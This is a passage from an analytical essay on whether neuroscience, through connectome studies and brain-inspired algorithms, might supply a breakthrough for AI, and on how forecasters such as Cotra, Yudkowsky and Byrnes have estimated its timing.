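A strict judge could count no discoveries, because engineers supplied most of the method in every famous case. A more generous judge could count the layered visual system and temporal-difference learning, and perhaps experience replay and attention. These figures are only illustrative, and they depend as much on the starting date as on the count. If the record starts in 2012, when deep learning took over computer vision, a count of zero over 14 years gives an estimated chance of 6% a year, which is higher only because the record is shorter.

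Laplace's rule also gives 1950 the same weight as 2025, although far more people were searching in 2025. If research effort doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much effort as all the years before them. Under the rule, a search that has failed so far has a roughly even chance of succeeding when the same amount of effort is spent again, so the 11% becomes nearly 50%. But the easier discoveries may have come first, which would lower the chance. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

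There may also be nothing to find. Suppose that a real trick would have had a 1.2% chance of turning up each year. The chance of its staying hidden for 83 years is then about 37%. Someone who began by thinking a trick as likely as not should now give it a probability of

0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%

The chance of finding it within ten years falls to 27% of 11%, or 3%. Reasonable people could therefore use the same history and reach estimates anywhere from 3% to 50%.

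### Can brain data reveal a principle?

Gershman doubts that collecting more data about the brain will be enough to discover its principles, because researchers can't find them just by looking at measurements. They have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, and neuroscientists have usually borrowed that idea from other fields. Letting an algorithm search the data doesn't avoid the problem, he says, since someone still has to interpret its output.

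Jonas and Kording (2017) tested something close to this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They had a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at once. The chip's "behaviours" were starting up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

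They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations that many programs use, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

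Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the examples the researchers showed had a direct role in setting it. An algorithm that sorts neurons by their connections found several types of transistor, but the chip has only one physical type. Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms that were only by-products. The methods did find the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but they did not produce anything like the explanation of the chip that an engineering student learns.

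In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called comparing a brain to a chip "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits, vary in how they respond, and change with learning. Sejnowski pointed out that a brain's software is its hardware. Most of these differences make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, but the last may help, because we should be able to learn more about what a brain computes from its wiring than about Donkey Kong from a chip's wiring. Zador was more sympathetic to the study, but he also thought the right dataset would be useful.

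The experiment was somewhat unfair to the methods. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. They also suggest that researchers with a good understanding of binary numbers might succeed by looking specifically for an adder. The simplest adder takes two binary digits and has two outputs. One is 1 when exactly one digit is 1, and the other, the carry, is 1 when both are. This illustrates Gershman's point, because researchers who didn't already know how to add in binary would see only some transistors with odd responses where others would recognise an adder.

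### What the wiring diagrams have shown

Biologists have had one complete wiring diagram of a nervous system since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The work took 15 years because the computer they had bought was too weak, so they had to trace the neurons by hand with coloured pens (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*).

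Researchers soon used the diagram to explain how the worm escapes from a touch. Touch cells in its tail connect to the circuit for crawling forwards, and those in its head connect to the circuit for crawling backwards. They confirmed this by killing the cells with a laser and stroking the worm with an eyebrow hair. Other behaviours proved harder to trace. Emmons (2024) says in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

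Such a discovery is hard to forecast partly because the wiring diagram omits some of the ways neurons communicate. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one by one and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps one family of these chemical signals and finds that they form a dense second network.

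Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the wiring of 64 types of cell and trained it to judge how an image is moving. It correctly predicted what many real cells respond to, although the researchers had not fitted it to any recordings. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring alone to predict that certain cells respond to edges at particular angles.

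These studies show that wiring diagrams can reveal function when researchers already have a good idea of what the circuit does. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, and in 1959 Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to edges at particular angles. A principle that nobody has thought of would be much harder to recognise in a wiring diagram.

Another approach is to build a real wiring diagram into an artificial network, train it on an unrelated task and test whether it outperforms one with scrambled wiring. Researchers can do this without knowing what to look for. In September 2026, a team including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and Google released the first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. It contains more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s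 brain map is*).

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the map to wire a network that learned to add numbers with sums up to 100. They compared it with networks whose connections they had shuffled while keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The network with the fly's wiring got 93% of new sums right, and the shuffled networks got 68%. On a small language task, matching descriptions to the order of two sensations in a fly's legs, the scores were 62% and 44%, compared with 17% for guessing.

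The advantage of the fly's wiring over shuffled wiring is more interesting than its accuracy, because a pocket calculator gets all the sums right. The advantage could mean that the wiring contains something useful for tasks no fly has faced, but the result doesn't identify what. Nearly 30% of the fly's connections have a partner running the other way, compared with about 0.5% after shuffling. Cho and colleagues suggest testing shuffles that preserve these pairs. If the pairs explain the advantage, engineers will have learned little, because they have used networks with two-way connections since at least Hopfield's model of 1982.

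Similar studies disagree about whether a fly's wiring helps artificial networks. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a controller with the fly's wiring learned to move a simulated fly faster than shuffled and standard networks did. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that an apparent advantage of fly wiring in a vision model largely disappeared when the fly-wired and shuffled networks started from the same random weights and the shuffling preserved each neuron's number of connections. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) shows that the result can also depend on how researchers handle the connections between sensory and motor neurons when they shuffle the wiring.

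*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the cubic-millimetre map from the MICrONS programme to show that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions would predict, even when they are in different areas. The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks on a simple classification task, and these developed the same pattern to about the same degree. The wiring rule is a real principle of the cortex, but artificial networks can develop it without anyone building it in.

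People who run such projects are more hopeful. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of MICrONS predicts that a new institute with at least $1 billion could map the circuits for decision-making in several species within five years, then use the results to build language models that reason better. Researchers from MICrONS have founded 12 companies, which shows that the work has commercial value but not that it has produced a principle for AI.

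Adam Marblestone told Patel that neuroscience needs much more powerful tools before it can answer the question, partly because its unknowns depend on one another. It is hard to work out what each area of the cortex predicts without knowing how the areas connect, and hard to recognise the learning rule without knowing what each area predicts. If he is right, progress could look slow for years and then speed up once researchers have a few of the answers. A forecaster could easily mistake the slow years for evidence that there is nothing to find.

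### Discoveries that had to wait

Even a published discovery can go unrecognised for a long time. LeCun's convolutional network read digits in 1989, but such networks didn't take over computer vision until 2012. The 2012 network had about 6,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the digit reader and learned from about 160 times as many images. In the 1990s, a careful reviewer could have concluded from the evidence that convolutional networks were useful for little besides reading cheques.

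Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its time, and that a good idea can lose because it doesn't. Graphics chips are very good at the large, regular multiplications that transformers need, but much worse at handling spikes that arrive at irregular times. A principle that relied on such spikes might therefore look useless until someone built hardware suited to them.

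This kind of delay is common. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues examined 22 million papers and found that many attracted little notice for decades before other researchers suddenly began to cite them. So a paper about rats might already describe the trick, without anyone having noticed its relevance to AI.

Gershman suggests that biology is more useful for checking ideas than for supplying them. If neuroscientists find evidence in the brain for an algorithm that engineers have already developed for AI, as they did with temporal-difference learning, he takes this as a good sign that the engineers are on the right track.

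A useful forecast should specify whether its date is for the idea or for the idea's effect on AI, because the two were 23 years apart for convolutional networks.

### Ordinary progress may get there first

A trick has to beat existing methods, and those keep getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This means that developers can reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the computation a year later. If a trick would make AI G times more efficient, ordinary progress at a rate of g a year makes up the difference in

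years = log G / log g

| Advantage of the trick | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 times | 6.4 years | 10.5 years |

Even a 100,000-fold advantage would therefore last only about as long as it takes to develop a new drug. If someone found such a trick in 2033, AI might no longer need it. These figures assume that the trend continues, but Popper warned against confusing trends with laws, because a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

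The bigger problem is that the sixfold figure measures computation, whereas the famous 100,000-fold gap between children and language models concerns data. For a standard language model,

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Developers can reduce the computation a model needs by using fewer weights, but this doesn't reduce the data it needs. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better on most tests. This was progress in efficiency by the usual measure, even though Chinchilla used nearly five times as much data.

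Cheaper computation helps narrow the data gap by letting developers train larger networks, which need fewer examples, or create artificial training text. But the data gap won't necessarily close in 6.4 years just because the computation gap would. A trick that saved data could stay valuable for much longer than one that saved computation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so better algorithms still depend on having enough chips to test them. His account makes it more plausible that engineering could substitute for a biological trick, because it implies that engineers keep finding improvements without help from the brain.

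AI now does some of this work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Such agents will probably speed up engineering more than biology. An AI can run thousands of small training experiments overnight, but each mouse in Xu's laboratory needed two months to learn its task. If analysis makes up half of a neuroscience project and AI does it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

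AI could also find the trick, either in existing brain data or by searching through learning rules. If it found the trick by searching, people might not know that the brain had used it first.

### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

Some forecasters have tried to avoid predicting discoveries by predicting computing power instead. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transformed the economy, and then when someone could afford it. One of her starting points was the computation a brain does on its way to adulthood, using a figure near the middle of Carlsmith's range:

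10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ operations

She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. But she gave this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5%. Her other starting points included all the computation in evolutionary history, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. Combining them gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022, she revised it to about 2040.

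Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, attacked this approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computation doesn't determine how much a machine needs, because the less its builders know, the more computation they need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and forecast powerful AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky also mentioned an old joke that forecasts always put powerful AI 30 years away, as Cotra's did.

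He was right that such a calculation can't predict ideas. But computing power does limit which ideas people can test, as the 23-year delay for convolutional networks shows. The lifetime figure has also held up better than you would expect from its 5% weight. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than 100 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and below the 10²⁷ she reached after multiplying it by 1,000.

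Byrnes objected from the other side in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could already afford that much computation, yet none had built such an AI. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program had used 10²³ operations in 2019. Byrnes replied that companies couldn't use an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

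He also thought that the multiplier should be well below one. Suppose 30 neurons pass activity around a loop to produce a steady rhythm. Simulating them all takes many calculations, but an engineer who understood their purpose could produce the same rhythm with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). If he is right about the trick, the computation needed for brain-like AI would fall suddenly when someone understood the algorithm, and nobody could predict that drop from trends in computing power.

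### How much warning would there be?

Byrnes thinks such a discovery could change the world quickly. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights, in 2019. A new algorithm could use many of the same chips, tools and experts, so in 2021 he guessed that preparing it for large-scale use would take three to six years. He considered it plausible, by which he meant a probability above about 25%, that the whole process would take less than ten years.

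By 2025 he expected even less warning. He thought a brain-like system would do nothing remarkable until nearly all its essential parts were in place. Once it did anything that seemed impressive compared with existing AI, he argued, researchers might need only another 0 to 30 person-years of work to make it far better than people at nearly everything. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months.

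One critic replied that the cortex might depend on something like 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, or at least harmless, so the critic argued that an AI with half of these innovations should already be better than one with none. People would see brain-like AI improve over years. Byrnes answered that a partial version could work, but only for things language models already do, so it would impress nobody.

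He has a point, because language models have set a high standard for any new approach. But the reply also weakens his forecast, because if the parts are useful separately, engineers could add them to existing models and progress would be gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he thinks the only important part those models lack is the cortex's algorithm. The dispute depends on whether that algorithm is a single idea, which nobody can tell before finding it.

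The history of convolutional networks partly supports each side. Their design had been public for decades, so anyone could have predicted their success. Yet most of the field was surprised in 2012, when a convolutional network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the next-best entry. A laboratory that discovers a trick today may also keep it secret. Sutskever already declines to describe the principle he thinks AI is missing.

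### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

Recent errors in forecasting AI progress are another reason to be humble about predicting such a discovery. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected the best models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

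Todd scored predictions about benchmarks, revenue and other things that were already growing, and people often underestimate exponential growth. Those results don't show that forecasts of a biological trick are also too cautious, because a discovery has no growth trend to extrapolate, and past forecasters of brain-inspired breakthroughs mostly expected too much too soon. If forecasters are still underestimating ordinary AI progress, the trick has even less time to matter than the sixfold trend suggests, at least where it would save computation.
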